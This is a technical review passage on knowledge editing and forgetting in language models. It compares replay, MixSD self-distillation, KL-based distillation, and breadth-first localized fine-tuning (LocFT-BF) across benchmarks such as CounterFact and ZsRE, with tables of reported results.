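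## Choosing training texts that disturb the model less

Output penalties add a term to the loss, but the training text can impose nearly the same constraint through ordinary cross-entropy. Suppose the pre-edit model answers a protected question $x'$ by drawing each token from its own probabilities, and training then uses that answer $y$ as a target. The average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta_0}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x')\big] = H\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x')\big) + D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x') \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\big).$$

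The entropy $H$ measures how varied the original model's answers are. It doesn't depend on the new weights, so minimising this loss is, on average, the same as minimising the KL penalty.

By contrast, training on text from people or databases, such as "The Turkish Red Crescent is based in Ankara", pushes the probability of "Ankara" towards 1, whatever it was before. This protects the model's correct answers from the edit, but it also changes wrong ones, which counts against locality.

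### Replaying old text

Mixing old text into the new training data is called replay. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that including just 1% pretraining text in the training mix significantly reduced forgetting when a model learned a new domain. If the stock of old text is too small, the model can overfit to it too. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also found that replay significantly reduced forgetting, measured as the loss on general web text.

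Developers often have no access to the original training data, but they can use the model to generate a substitute. In one test in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), replaying text the model had generated eliminated forgetting. A KL penalty on the replayed text worked best, and plain next-token training did almost as well, as expected from the equation above. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) argues that replay works by changing where training converges, so that the model still retains the old facts at that point.

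Replay has worked less well when the new material is a set of isolated facts. Zhu and colleagues found that balanced batches alone did not prevent forgetting. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, half of the training questions covered facts the model already knew, but it still forgot many other facts it had known.

### Extra texts for each edit

Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, used much more replay per edit. They started from plain fine-tuning on the whole sentence that states the new fact, and made two changes. The first was to calculate the loss only on the answer, so that training no longer pushes the model to predict the words of the prompt. The second was to add texts. With $\mathcal{E}$ for the edits, $\mathcal{P}$ for paraphrases and $\mathcal{R}$ for facts to replay, the loss is

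$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\, \in\, \mathcal{E} \cup \mathcal{P} \cup \mathcal{R}} \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The number of texts of each type, rather than a multiplier, sets the strength of preservation. For each of 10,000 edits, Gangadhar and Stratos added 15 paraphrases and 20 random facts from the dataset's training split, which gave 360,000 texts. They used crude paraphrases, each made by putting a few random words from the unedited model before the original prompt.

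They trained GPT-J with LoRA and scored CounterFact in the original, lenient way.

| GPT-J, 10,000 CounterFact edits | Reliability | Generalisation | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Loss on the whole sentence | 79.6 | 58.5 | 36.8 |
| Loss on the answer only | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 |
| with paraphrases | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.0 |
| with paraphrases and random facts | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 |
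| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

Paraphrases account for most of the gain in generalisation, and random facts for nearly all of the gain on neighbouring facts. However, both additions resemble the test. The paraphrases start with irrelevant text, as CounterFact's own rephrasings do, and the random facts come from the same collection as the neighbouring ones, although Gangadhar and Stratos removed any that appeared in the evaluation. The random facts may not all be true, since one of the paper's two examples places Haines Borough, which is in Alaska, in Nevada. Training on them may therefore have helped partly by showing the model that different subjects need different answers.

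On ZsRE, the score for unrelated questions, which counts correct answers, rose from 27.0 before editing to 35.6 after it. Training therefore changed some unrelated answers, though for the better.

Gangadhar and Stratos also ran one of the few mass-editing tests of global fine-tuning. When they trained all the weights of GPT-2 XL on CounterFact with the same additions, the model scored 91.2 on generalisation, and its score on neighbouring facts fell from 78.3 to 74.4. LoRA scored 86.5 on generalisation and 74.3 on neighbouring facts. So training every weight need not ruin neighbouring facts if the training texts are suitable, at least under lenient scoring.

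Choosing which layers to train also helped. In GPT-J, training only layers 3 to 5 without LoRA raised the neighbouring-facts score from 72.0 to 80.2, though the choice of layers may not account for the whole gain because the comparison also changes the use of LoRA. The random facts were still essential, since training the same three layers without them gave a score of only 54.2.

For single edits to GPT-2 XL, training on the 15 most similar facts worked better than training on random ones. With the similar facts, the model scored 87.3 on generalisation and 69.0 on neighbouring facts. Meng and colleagues' cap on weight movement had protected neighbouring facts about equally well but generalised far worse.

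The edited GPT-J produced poor text, and its fluency score, which falls when text is repetitive, dropped from 622 to 352. Adding a small loss on random Wikipedia text raised the score to 609 and lowered the overall edit score only from 86.5 to 84.8. Replaying short facts evidently protected short answers but not longer writing. Gangadhar and Stratos did not try to preserve general capabilities and left that to later work.

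### MixSD's mixed answers

*MIXSD* (2026) changes the wording of the new fact itself. Its hypothesis is that forgetting comes from training on text the model finds improbable. People or other systems usually write the training answers, so the phrasing and format may be unlikely under the model even where the content is not. The paper measures this mismatch by the average negative log-probability of the target tokens under the original model:

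$$\mathcal{N}(D) = \frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|}\sum_i \sum_t -\log p_{\theta_0}(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t}).$$

The idea fits the error term in the interference formula, which is larger for less probable target tokens.

MixSD has the original model write its own training answers using two prompts, an expert prompt with the question and the correct answer, and a naive prompt with only the question. At each position, the model generates a next token under each prompt, continuing the same partial answer. MixSD keeps the naive token with probability $\lambda$, the mixing rate, and the expert token otherwise. Here is a possible run for the Gazi University edit, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and each word treated as one token.

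| Text so far | Expert token | Naive token | Draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | The | Gazi | naive |
| Gazi | University | University | expert |
| Gazi University | is | is | naive |
| Gazi University is | located | based | naive |
| Gazi University is based | in | in | expert |
| Gazi University is based in | Glasgow | Ankara | expert |

The target becomes "Gazi University is based in Glasgow", and the model then trains on it with ordinary cross-entropy, given only the question. If the last draw had come out differently, the sentence would have ended in "Ankara". An automatic check rejects wrong answers such as "Ankara", and the model generates a new answer up to ten times before the method drops the example. With a mixing rate of 0, every token comes from the expert prompt, so the model restates the fact in its own words.

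### What MixSD preserved

The main experiment taught three Qwen3 models a small set of invented facts about invented people, places and organisations. The training details include no LoRA or frozen layers, and the paper's measure of weight movement covers every parameter, so this was almost certainly global fine-tuning. The table gives the average score on five benchmarks, with recall of the new facts in brackets.

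| Qwen3 model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | MixSD, $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.3$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights | 56.5 | 14.3 (99%) | 8.6 (96%) | 39.9 (100%) | 40.3 (97%) | 36.1 (71%) |
| 4 billion | 82.6 | 43.2 (100%) | 76.4 (99%) | 74.3 (94%) | 77.5 (89%) | 79.9 (85%) |
| 8 billion | 72.2 | 46.1 (100%) | 66.7 (100%) | 70.0 (99%) | 72.4 (97%) | 70.8 (73%) |

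In the 4-billion-weight model, restating the facts without mixing gave most of the benefit. Raising the mixing rate from 0 to 0.5 added about one point but lowered recall by ten points. Mixing mattered far more in the smallest model, where restatement alone did worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

The averages also hide a large difference between benchmarks. These are the scores of the 4-billion-weight model:

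| Benchmark | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | MixSD, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 62.9 | 6.7 | 55.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 94.2 | 33.2 | 94.8 |
| GSM8K | 92.6 | 23.4 | 93.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 86.0 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| MMLU | 77.6 | 68.1 | 59.9 |

MixSD's advantage came entirely from mathematics. On MMLU, the only one of the five benchmarks that mainly tests knowledge, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. But in the 8-billion-weight model it scored higher on MMLU, 71.5 against 67.4, so the evidence that it protects stored knowledge is mixed.

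The decline in mathematics performance looks more like a change in how the models answer than a loss of skill. Ordinary fine-tuning trained the models on short answers with no reasoning, and the smallest model then answered 96% of the AIME problems in that style. *InstructReplay* (2026) likewise notes that forgetting often reflects a shift in how a model responds, and replays assistant replies during factual fine-tuning to preserve general behaviour.

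Models learned less from real questions with MixSD than with ordinary fine-tuning. Before training, the 4-billion-weight model correctly answered 3.4% of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. After one pass over those questions, it answered 18.8% correctly with ordinary fine-tuning and 10.5% with MixSD at a rate of 0.3. Its benchmark average was 26.6 with ordinary fine-tuning and 76.2 with MixSD, though some of that protection may come from learning fewer facts.

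### Invented names in unrelated answers

When fine-tuned on a larger set of invented facts, the smallest Qwen3 began answering unrelated questions with names from those facts. Its MMLU score after ordinary fine-tuning was 0.4%. Of its wrong answers, 50.7% contained an invented name from the training data, another 48.0% were short template answers without reasoning, and only 0.4% showed coherent reasoning that led to a wrong answer. In another run, the fine-tuned model answered an arithmetic question with "Ormavel Valley", one of the invented places.

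With MixSD, at most 3.4% of the wrong answers contained invented names, and at least 71% were normal mistakes. But the model was still badly damaged. At a mixing rate of 0.5, its MMLU score fell from 58.5 before training to 23.5, and its average over the five benchmarks fell from 56.5 to 20.7.

### Editing existing facts

Invented facts don't contradict anything the model has learned, so the researchers tested real edits with 100 changed facts from MQuAKE, a collection for testing whether edits carry over to questions that take several facts to answer. MEMIT changed MLP matrices in 9 to 11 layers, while the other two methods appear to have trained all the weights. The table again gives benchmark averages, with recall of the edits in brackets.

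| Qwen3 model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | MixSD, $\lambda = 0.3$ | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion weights | 56.5 | 7.8 (100%) | 17.6 (97%) | 55.1 (60%) |
| 4 billion | 82.7 | 35.3 (100%) | 76.0 (97%) | 81.6 (53%) |
| 8 billion | 72.2 | 39.4 (100%) | 70.0 (99%) | 71.4 (70%) |

With MixSD, the two larger models learned nearly every edit and kept more than 90% of their average benchmark score. When the prompt supplied the relevant facts, models trained with MixSD answered 84 to 95% of the questions correctly, compared with 41 to 58% after ordinary fine-tuning.

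None of these tests measures locality. A model can keep its arithmetic ability and still give wrong answers about facts close to the edited ones, as happened with CrispEdit on CounterFact.

### Distance and direction

*MIXSD* also tests whether forgetting depends on how far the weights move or on which way. For a weight change $\Delta$ and a diagonal estimate $F$ of the Fisher information, it defines the alignment ratio

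$$R = \frac{\Delta^\top F \Delta \,/\, \|\Delta\|^2}{\operatorname{tr}(F)/d},$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. A random direction gives a ratio of about 1, and a higher ratio means that the change concentrates on sensitive weights. Across 40 to 45 checkpoints per model, the ratio's correlation with the average benchmark loss was 0.56, 0.82 and 0.57, from the smallest model to the largest. For squared distance, the correlations were 0.34, 0.02 and 0.10.

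The distance the model moved did not predict how many points it lost. On the small set of invented facts, the 4-billion-weight model moved a squared distance of 28.2 and lost 39.4 points under ordinary fine-tuning, but moved 68.5 and lost 5.1 points under MixSD at a rate of 0.5.

The ratio doesn't fully explain the difference either. The quadratic estimate of damage is proportional to the ratio times the squared distance. This product is 28 for ordinary fine-tuning, which had a ratio of 0.99, and 45 for MixSD, which had a ratio of 0.65. The formula wrongly predicts more damage from MixSD, as it does for the other two models on these facts. The researchers also estimated $F$ from 979 examples from the same five benchmarks they used to measure forgetting, so the correlation is about sensitivity for those tasks, not for the model's knowledge in general.

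### Whether improbable tokens cause the damage

Text that states a surprising fact must contain at least one improbable token. If the model already gave "Glasgow" a high probability, the fact would not need editing. Mixing can remove unusual phrasing and formatting around the answer, but a correct target must still include the answer.

Before fine-tuning, the 4-billion-weight model assigned a probability below about 0.03% to 27.7% of the tokens in the ordinary targets, but to only 2.7% of those in the targets made with MixSD at a rate of 0.5. The number of such tokens still rose from 572 to 2,339, because the targets grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly 90,000. Nearly all the distinct tokens that were improbable in the ordinary targets also appeared in the mixed ones.

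MixSD therefore dilutes the improbable tokens with a large amount of text to which the model already assigns high probability. The equation at the start of this section implies that such text acts like an output penalty, but only roughly, because MixSD always takes the most probable token instead of sampling at random. Its benefit may come largely from this built-in replay. The paper's comparisons don't include a direct test, which would keep the original short answers and add an equal amount of the model's own writing on other subjects.

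Other experiments suggest that improbable wording is at most part of the cause. Kaplan and colleagues found that name-like subjects caused far more forgetting than random identifiers with the same kind of answer, which points to overlap between subjects instead. But Sun and colleagues used stepping stones to make the surprising word more predictable, which mixing cannot do, and the word then leaked less.

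Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested rewording more directly. They trained models on 5,000 synthetic news articles that contradict what the models had learned, either as written or as reworded by the model. For the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5, the original articles lowered the score on hard mathematics from 49.9 to 24.5, and the reworded ones lowered it to 28.3. On instruction following, the reworded articles did slightly more harm than the originals. Rewording therefore gave little protection here, perhaps because news articles are already fluent prose and leave less to fix than a bare answer does.

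### Learning from a copy that has read the fact

Padmanabhan and colleagues propose a different method, DiSC, which doesn't require the model to generate text. It splits each article at several sentence boundaries. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, predicts a sentence given all the text before it. The model being trained, the student, is given only that sentence and learns to match the teacher's probabilities, so it has to store what the earlier sentences contained.

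On the news questions, Qwen2.5 scored 44.2% with DiSC and 40.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. DiSC also kept the hard mathematics score at 44.3, but a lower learning rate explains much of that protection, since fine-tuning with a lower rate kept the score at 45.2. That gentler fine-tuning reached only 36.3% on the news questions, so the advantage of DiSC was that the model learned more with a similar amount of damage.

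On-policy self-distillation also uses a teacher that is given the fact, but the student writes the training text by answering the question without help. The teacher then supplies better probabilities for each token of that answer. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used this method to teach the same Qwen2.5 model about natural disasters in 2025. The model gave fully correct answers to 89% of direct questions, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98%, compared with 80%. Training took about four times as long. On a science task, the method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in a 3-billion-weight model, which was too weak at using the examples in its prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting only after teaching skills, so these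 results don't show how well the method preserves old facts.

The direction of the KL loss between student and teacher matters a great deal. Forward KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{teacher} \,\|\, \text{student})$, weights each token by the teacher's probability, while reverse KL weights it by the student's. Suppose the student gives "Ankara" 0.999 and "Glasgow" 0.001, and the teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The gradient on Glasgow's logit is −0.95 under forward KL and about −0.01 under reverse KL. An edit must move the student towards an answer it gives almost no probability, and reverse KL barely does so.

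Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, confirmed this by training with LoRA on random lookup tables that stood in for facts. Switching from reverse to forward KL raised recall from 11% to 54% in the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 and from 33% to 94% in a small Gemma model. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the text made almost no difference. When they used reverse KL on 809 real questions about 2026, the student's accuracy fell from 11.3% to 9.6%, although its teacher scored 84.6%.

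Self-written text doesn't reliably prevent forgetting either. In *MIXSD*, on-policy runs with forward KL learned at least 99% of the small set of invented facts in all three models. Their benchmark average was 60.6 in the 4-billion-weight model, between ordinary fine-tuning and MixSD, but only 5.1 in the smallest model, below both. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers to programming tasks caused more forgetting than on-policy training, but the two methods differed in loss as well as text.

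*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) compared student-written with teacher-written training text in 1,200 runs that trained all the weights. The choice changed the median score on general benchmarks by less than a point. On tasks that contradicted the model's habits, such as arithmetic in base nine, teacher-written text raised accuracy by a median of 8 points. Edits also contradict what a model has learned, so this result favours teacher-written text for editing, although none of the tasks involved changing facts.

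Kaplan and colleagues obtained the clearest protection of old facts with fixed texts. They first trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on known facts for one epoch, to teach it the question format, and froze a copy. They then trained all the weights on known and new facts together, with a KL penalty that kept the model's outputs on those questions close to the copy's. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 for ordinary fine-tuning, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Both runs replayed the same known facts, so the improvement came from matching the copy's probabilities. Final accuracy on the old facts was 91% with this method and between 78% and 84% with EWC, LoRA or penalties on weight movement.

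## Making thousands of edits

A model in regular use keeps needing corrections, and each one changes weights that earlier corrections already changed. After a thousand edits, the model should give all thousand new answers and answer everything else as it did before the first edit. In practice, later edits overwrite earlier ones, and the model's other answers drift further from the originals as the edits add up.

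The linear memory shows how both happen. If edit $i$ has key $k_i$ and changes the output there by $r_i$, then after $n$ edits the output at another key $k'$ has changed by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{k_i^\top k'}{k_i^\top k_i}\; r_i.$$

Suppose each of 1,000 edits shifts the lead of some protected answer by 0.1. If the shifts raise and lower the lead at random, they mostly cancel, and the total shift is typically about $0.1 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 3$. If they all lower it, the lead falls by 100. Later edits can overwrite an earlier one in the same way, with $k'$ as the earlier edit's key. The loss on the thousandth edit doesn't include the first edit, so the first is as exposed as any other fact.

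### Gradual and sudden forgetting

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, tracked this damage in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They made CounterFact edits one at a time, never editing the same subject twice, and regularly retested the models on earlier edits and four language tasks. They mainly studied the local editors ROME and MEMIT. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the single layer that ROME edits, limiting how much it could change because the model broke down immediately without a limit.

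With capped fine-tuning, the model learned each new edit but retained only a few earlier ones at any time. Its performance on the language tasks declined steadily despite the cap, perhaps because the cap limited each update but not the total change across updates.

Forgetting was much slower with ROME at first. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, the model abruptly lost nearly all its earlier edits, failed the language tasks and could no longer be edited. The distance between the edited layer's weights and their original values grew gradually until that point, then jumped.

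Gupta and colleagues found that the edit that triggered ROME's collapse also collapsed an untouched model when they applied it first, so accumulated edits did not cause the collapse. Such edits changed the layer's weights about 400 times as much as normal ones. With MEMIT, GPT-J lasted for about 1,400 edits before similarly large changes appeared. The edits that triggered them were harmless when made first, so the earlier edits contributed to the collapse.

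Newer local editors keep working through more edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that scores for fine-tuning, MEMIT and AlphaEdit often fell to near zero over 20,000 edits, while several methods that rescale each update using running statistics of the model's internal features mostly remained stable. The method in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) stores summary statistics of all the edits so far and uses them to recalculate the edited weights from the original ones each time, so updates don't build on one another. When several layers are edited, the result is less close to that of making all the edits at once, because changes to the earlier layers make the statistics stored for the later layers out of date.

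### Five edits in two orders

Fine-tuning can also avoid overwriting old edits by training on them again. Yang and colleagues distinguish two orders of training. Depth-first training repeats one edit until the model has learned it, then moves to the next and never goes back. Breadth-first training goes through the whole set of edits several times, as ordinary fine-tuning does.

Suppose five edits move five universities to Glasgow, Lyon, Porto, Turin and Bergen, in that order. A linear memory gives each university a score for each of the five new cities, and all the scores start at 0. Each university should end with a score of 1 for its new city and 0 for the other four. Each university's key has length 1, and any two keys have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Each time an edit is applied, it makes the smallest weight change that corrects all five scores for its university.

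The first edit gives the first university a score of 1 for Glasgow. It also gives the second university a score of 0.6, because the two overlap. The second edit removes that 0.6, which also lowers the first university's Glasgow score by 60% of that amount, to 0.64. Later edits reduce it further.

| New city | Its score after one pass | Best wrong city after one pass | Its score after two passes | Best wrong city after two passes |
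|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Lyon | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Porto | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Turin | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Bergen | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Depth-first training stops after one pass. The memory's output for the first three universities is then Bergen, the target of the last edit, even though it had learned each location perfectly when first trained on it. A second pass corrects all three. With more passes, the scores for the right answers approach 1 and those for the wrong answers approach 0, because one matrix can satisfy all five edits. In a real network, breadth-first training also takes a small step at each visit instead of making a full correction.

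### Changing only the order

Yang and colleagues tested the two orders on 1,000 edits at a time, keeping the batch size at one and the other settings unchanged. The table shows their ZsRE results for FT-M, which trains one layer on the whole answer, and AdaLoRA, a low-rank method. Each cell gives the depth-first score, then the breadth-first score.

| Model and method | Reliability | Generalisation | Capability | Capability before editing |
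|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, FT-M | 75.3 → 99.7 | 67.2 → 91.8 | 28.3 → 39.3 | 57.3 |
| Mistral, FT-M | 41.1 → 100.0 | 24.6 → 83.5 | 18.1 → 15.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5, FT-M | 58.7 → 99.8 | 34.6 → 77.6 | 25.4 → 34.3 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3, AdaLoRA | 3.8 → 90.5 | 3.3 → 69.7 | 44.8 → 49.9 | 57.3 |
| Mistral, AdaLoRA | 2.5 → 88.5 | 2.4 → 74.7 | 25.4 → 41.3 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5, AdaLoRA | 3.4 → 90.6 | 2.5 → 54.0 | 53.5 → 51.2 | 58.5 |

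The new order made these methods far more reliable, and the same pattern appeared on CounterFact. So a low depth-first score is weak evidence that a method can't learn facts. AdaLoRA's score rose from 3.8% to 90.5% when it could revisit the edits.

To see where the depth-first losses occurred, Yang and colleagues divided the 1,000 edits to Llama 3 into five equal groups and trained on them with FT-M. After depth-first training on all five groups, the model's success rates were 51%, 71%, 76%, 86% and 96%, in the order the groups were trained. The oldest edits had the lowest success rate, as in the five-university example. After five breadth-first passes, every group's success rate was between 97% and 99%.

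Ikram and colleagues obtained partly similar results when they fine-tuned five matrices of Llama 3 on 3,000 edits, either all together or in successive batches. Training on all the edits together gave higher reliability with context on ZsRE (46.8%, against 3.6% for successive batches) and WikiBigEdit (23.3% against 13.4%), but lower reliability on CounterFact (12.3% against 19.1%). But training in successive batches harmed arithmetic more on all three datasets. After the CounterFact edits, the GSM8K score was 0.0 for successive batches and 18.0 for training together.

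### Larger batches

Breadth-first order prevented most of the overwriting but not the drift. With nearly every edit in place, FT-M still left Llama 3's average capability score 18 points below the original model's. Yang and colleagues therefore increased the batch size, so that each update averaged the gradients of many edits. This raised FT-M's capability score substantially, putting it above AdaLoRA's, but slightly reduced generalisation.

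They attribute the improvement to steadier gradients. An update computed from one edit reflects the peculiarities of that sentence, and averaging over many edits cancels some of them. But larger batches also mean fewer updates. One pass over 1,000 edits takes 1,000 updates at a batch size of one and ten at a batch size of 100. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per update, so with the same learning rate and number of passes, the weights can move only about a hundredth as far at the larger batch size. This smaller movement could explain some of the improvement, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

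### Which weights to train

FT-M trains a layer that earlier research on local editing had identified. Yang and colleagues tested that choice by searching every layer of three models. In each layer they tried training five options: the entire layer, the attention part, the whole MLP, the MLP's up-projection matrix alone, and its down-projection matrix alone. For Llama 3, which has 32 layers, this meant 160 runs of 1,000 ZsRE edits each.

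The model learned the edits almost perfectly when fine-tuned at nearly any of the locations. This weakens the case for looking for where a model stores a fact, since a successful edit at some layer is no evidence that the fact was stored there.

The locations differed more in their side effects. Generalisation was highest in early layers, roughly the third to the eighth, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. It was also better when more of the layer could change. Capability held up best when only the up-projection or down-projection could change, and later layers preserved it better than middle ones. Choosing a location therefore meant trading generalisation against capability. Yang and colleagues prioritised capability because they expected extra training text to improve generalisation.

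They chose the down-projection in layer 22 for Llama 3, the down-projection in layer 6 for Qwen2.5, and all of layer 23 for Mistral. They generally recommend training a down-projection in a later layer. Only Llama 3's best location fits that description, but later layers also worked well in Qwen2.5. The advice also worked for a model outside the search, a small Qwen model that routes its input through different expert subnetworks. After 1,000 edits from a new dataset, that model's reliability was 96.3%, and its capability average had fallen only from 47.1 to 45.6.

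### LocFT-BF at 3,000 and 100,000 edits

LocFT-BF combines the three changes: breadth-first order, larger batches and a chosen location. It adds no penalty, projection or replayed text. Yang and colleagues tested it on 3,000 edits from each of three datasets and had the models write out their own answers. Each cell lists reliability, generalisation and capability.

| 3,000 edits with LocFT-BF | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
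|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 99.0 / 75.8 / 57.0 | 98.9 / 49.6 / 42.7 | 98.9 / 74.4 / 59.1 |
| CounterFact | 99.7 / 33.2 / 57.1 | 99.7 / 39.5 / 41.5 | 99.7 / 11.8 / 58.5 |
| WikiBigEdit | 98.9 / 73.8 / 56.9 | 98.9 / 75.0 / 42.4 | 99.4 / 53.3 / 59.8 |
| Capability before editing | 57.3 | 44.8 | 58.5 |

Reliability was on average 33.7 points higher than that of the best competing method in each test. Most competitors also varied more between models. AlphaEdit, for example, reached 64.5% on ZsRE in Llama 3 but only 3.3% in Mistral.

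LocFT-BF generalised poorly on CounterFact because its training prompts had no irrelevant text before them. Adding five copies of each prompt, each with random opening text, raised generalisation from 11.8% to 44.9% in Qwen2.5 and from 33.2% to 50.9% in Llama 3, with almost no effect on capability.

The tests do not measure locality. When Ikram and colleagues later made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 with LocFT-BF, the model's score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.4 to 44.6.

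Yang and colleagues then made up to 100,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Reliability stayed close to perfect and capability stayed close to its original level, but generalisation declined. Models edited with the two strongest competing methods, RLEdit and UltraEdit, lost capability sharply beyond 20,000 edits.

The method also worked on larger models. Searching all the layers of the 72-billion-weight Qwen2.5 would have taken too much computation, so Yang and colleagues chose two layers based on the one edited in the 7-billion-weight model. That was the seventh of 28, so they tried the seventh of 80 and the twentieth, which is at the same relative depth. With 1,000 edits, both choices gave at least 98.6% reliability, but generalisation was between 65% and 69%, compared with 83.4% in the smaller model. With 100,000 edits, the largest model reached 99.8% reliability and 57.6% generalisation,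 and its capability average fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

LocFT-BF was tested on a different task from the editors in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. Yang and colleagues describe its edits as sequential, but breadth-first training needs the whole collection from the start and goes through it repeatedly. The results show that one matrix can hold 100,000 edits supplied together, but they leave open whether a model would still work after 100,000 separate rounds of training.

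### Training every weight

Yang and colleagues excluded training several layers or the whole model from their search because both performed poorly and damaged general capabilities. In an appendix, they report results for full fine-tuning on 3,000 edits with LlamaFactory, a standard training library. The next table compares these results with LocFT-BF in the same library. Each cell gives reliability, generalisation and capability.

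| Model and test set | All weights | One location | Capability before editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, ZsRE | 98.5 / 87.6 / 40.4 | 95.1 / 79.1 / 56.0 | 57.3 |
| Llama 3, CounterFact | 99.6 / 95.1 / 31.5 | 99.1 / 71.5 / 56.6 | 57.3 |
| Mistral, ZsRE | 96.4 / 87.4 / 16.1 | 95.0 / 71.4 / 41.4 | 44.8 |
| Mistral, CounterFact | 99.5 / 95.7 / 15.6 | 98.8 / 58.6 / 41.7 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5, ZsRE | 99.2 / 84.7 / 59.1 | 98.8 / 75.7 / 60.8 | 58.5 |
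| Qwen2.5, CounterFact | 99.7 / 76.2 / 53.5 | 99.4 / 41.8 / 59.3 | 58.5 |

With global fine-tuning, the models learned more of the edits in every row and generalised much better, particularly on CounterFact. The loss of capability was severe in Mistral and large in Llama 3, but Qwen2.5 lost none on ZsRE and five points on CounterFact. The pattern was the same on WikiBigEdit.

Yang and colleagues conclude that full fine-tuning is too destructive for practical editing. This fits the results for Llama 3 and Mistral, but the Qwen2.5 results show that letting every weight change doesn't always cause such damage. Neither the full runs nor LocFT-BF used a cap on weight movement, an output penalty or replayed text, but LocFT-BF froze more than 99% of Llama 3's weights, which is a strong constraint. If the two runs used the same learning rate, Adam also moved the full model's weights about eleven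 times as far per step.

Ikram and colleagues' results support this reading for training several layers. Plain fine-tuning of five matrices damaged Llama 3's arithmetic, but training the same five with the curvature projection did not, so the number of layers alone did not cause the damage. The evidence for training the whole model is less direct. Gangadhar and Stratos limited the damage from global fine-tuning with replayed facts, and Kaplan and colleagues limited it with a KL penalty. But both used smaller models, and Kaplan and colleagues taught new facts instead of changing old ones.

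The exclusion therefore shows that unconstrained global fine-tuning damaged two of three models, and that freezing most of the weights was a simple way to prevent this damage. Testing whether global fine-tuning itself is at fault would require training all of Llama 3's weights on the same edits with an output penalty or replayed text, and with a learning rate chosen for that run.

The appendix also shows that the choice of software can greatly affect the results. On the same CounterFact edits to Llama 3, LocFT-BF's generalisation was 33.2% with Yang and colleagues' own code and 71.5% with LlamaFactory. They suggest that the difference may come from details such as whether the code averages the loss over tokens or over examples.

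### The cost of keeping old edits

Breadth-first training requires the text of every earlier edit. Ikram and colleagues object that storing this text can be impractical when there are many rounds of edits, or unacceptable when the edits contain private information. For example, someone who corrects a model's statements about a named person may have to delete the text of the correction afterwards.

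Yang and colleagues answer that edits rarely arrive one by one and that training is fast. A developer can add each new edit to the collection and retrain, or wait until a small batch has built up. The paper reports 0.27 seconds per edit for ZsRE in Llama 3, so 3,000 edits take about 14 minutes if they all arrive together. If they arrive one at a time and the developer retrains on the whole collection after each, the runs process about 4.5 million edits and take two weeks. Waiting for batches of 100 reduces this to three and a half hours but delays when corrections take effect.

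Starting every run from the pre-edit model would also keep drift from building up across rounds, because the final weights would always come from a single round of training.

Storing the text is also not the only way to protect old edits, since CrispEdit-Seq does so with curvature statistics alone.

### Whether one layer runs out of room

Ikram and colleagues also conclude that a single layer lacks the capacity for larger updates. In their tests on Llama 3, raising the number of ZsRE edits from 3,000 to 10,000 cut LocFT-BF's reliability from 69.5% to 53.5% with context and from 25.2% to 11.5% without it. CrispEdit, which trains five matrices, lost only about three points with context, though far more without it. Zhu and colleagues had given the same explanation, a lack of capacity, when their results in BERT declined with more facts.

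A rough calculation suggests that a model is unlikely to run out of room for thousands of edits. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained models on sequences of random tokens, which a model can predict only by memorising them. Low-rank adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per trained weight in a small model, and full fine-tuning of the same model stored 3.95. At 2 bits per weight, the 59 million weights of Llama 3's down-projection matrix could hold about 118 million bits. An answer of four tokens, each with an initial probability of one in 6,000, carries about 50 bits. Ten thousand such answers need 500,000 bits, or 0.4% of the matrix's estimated capacity.

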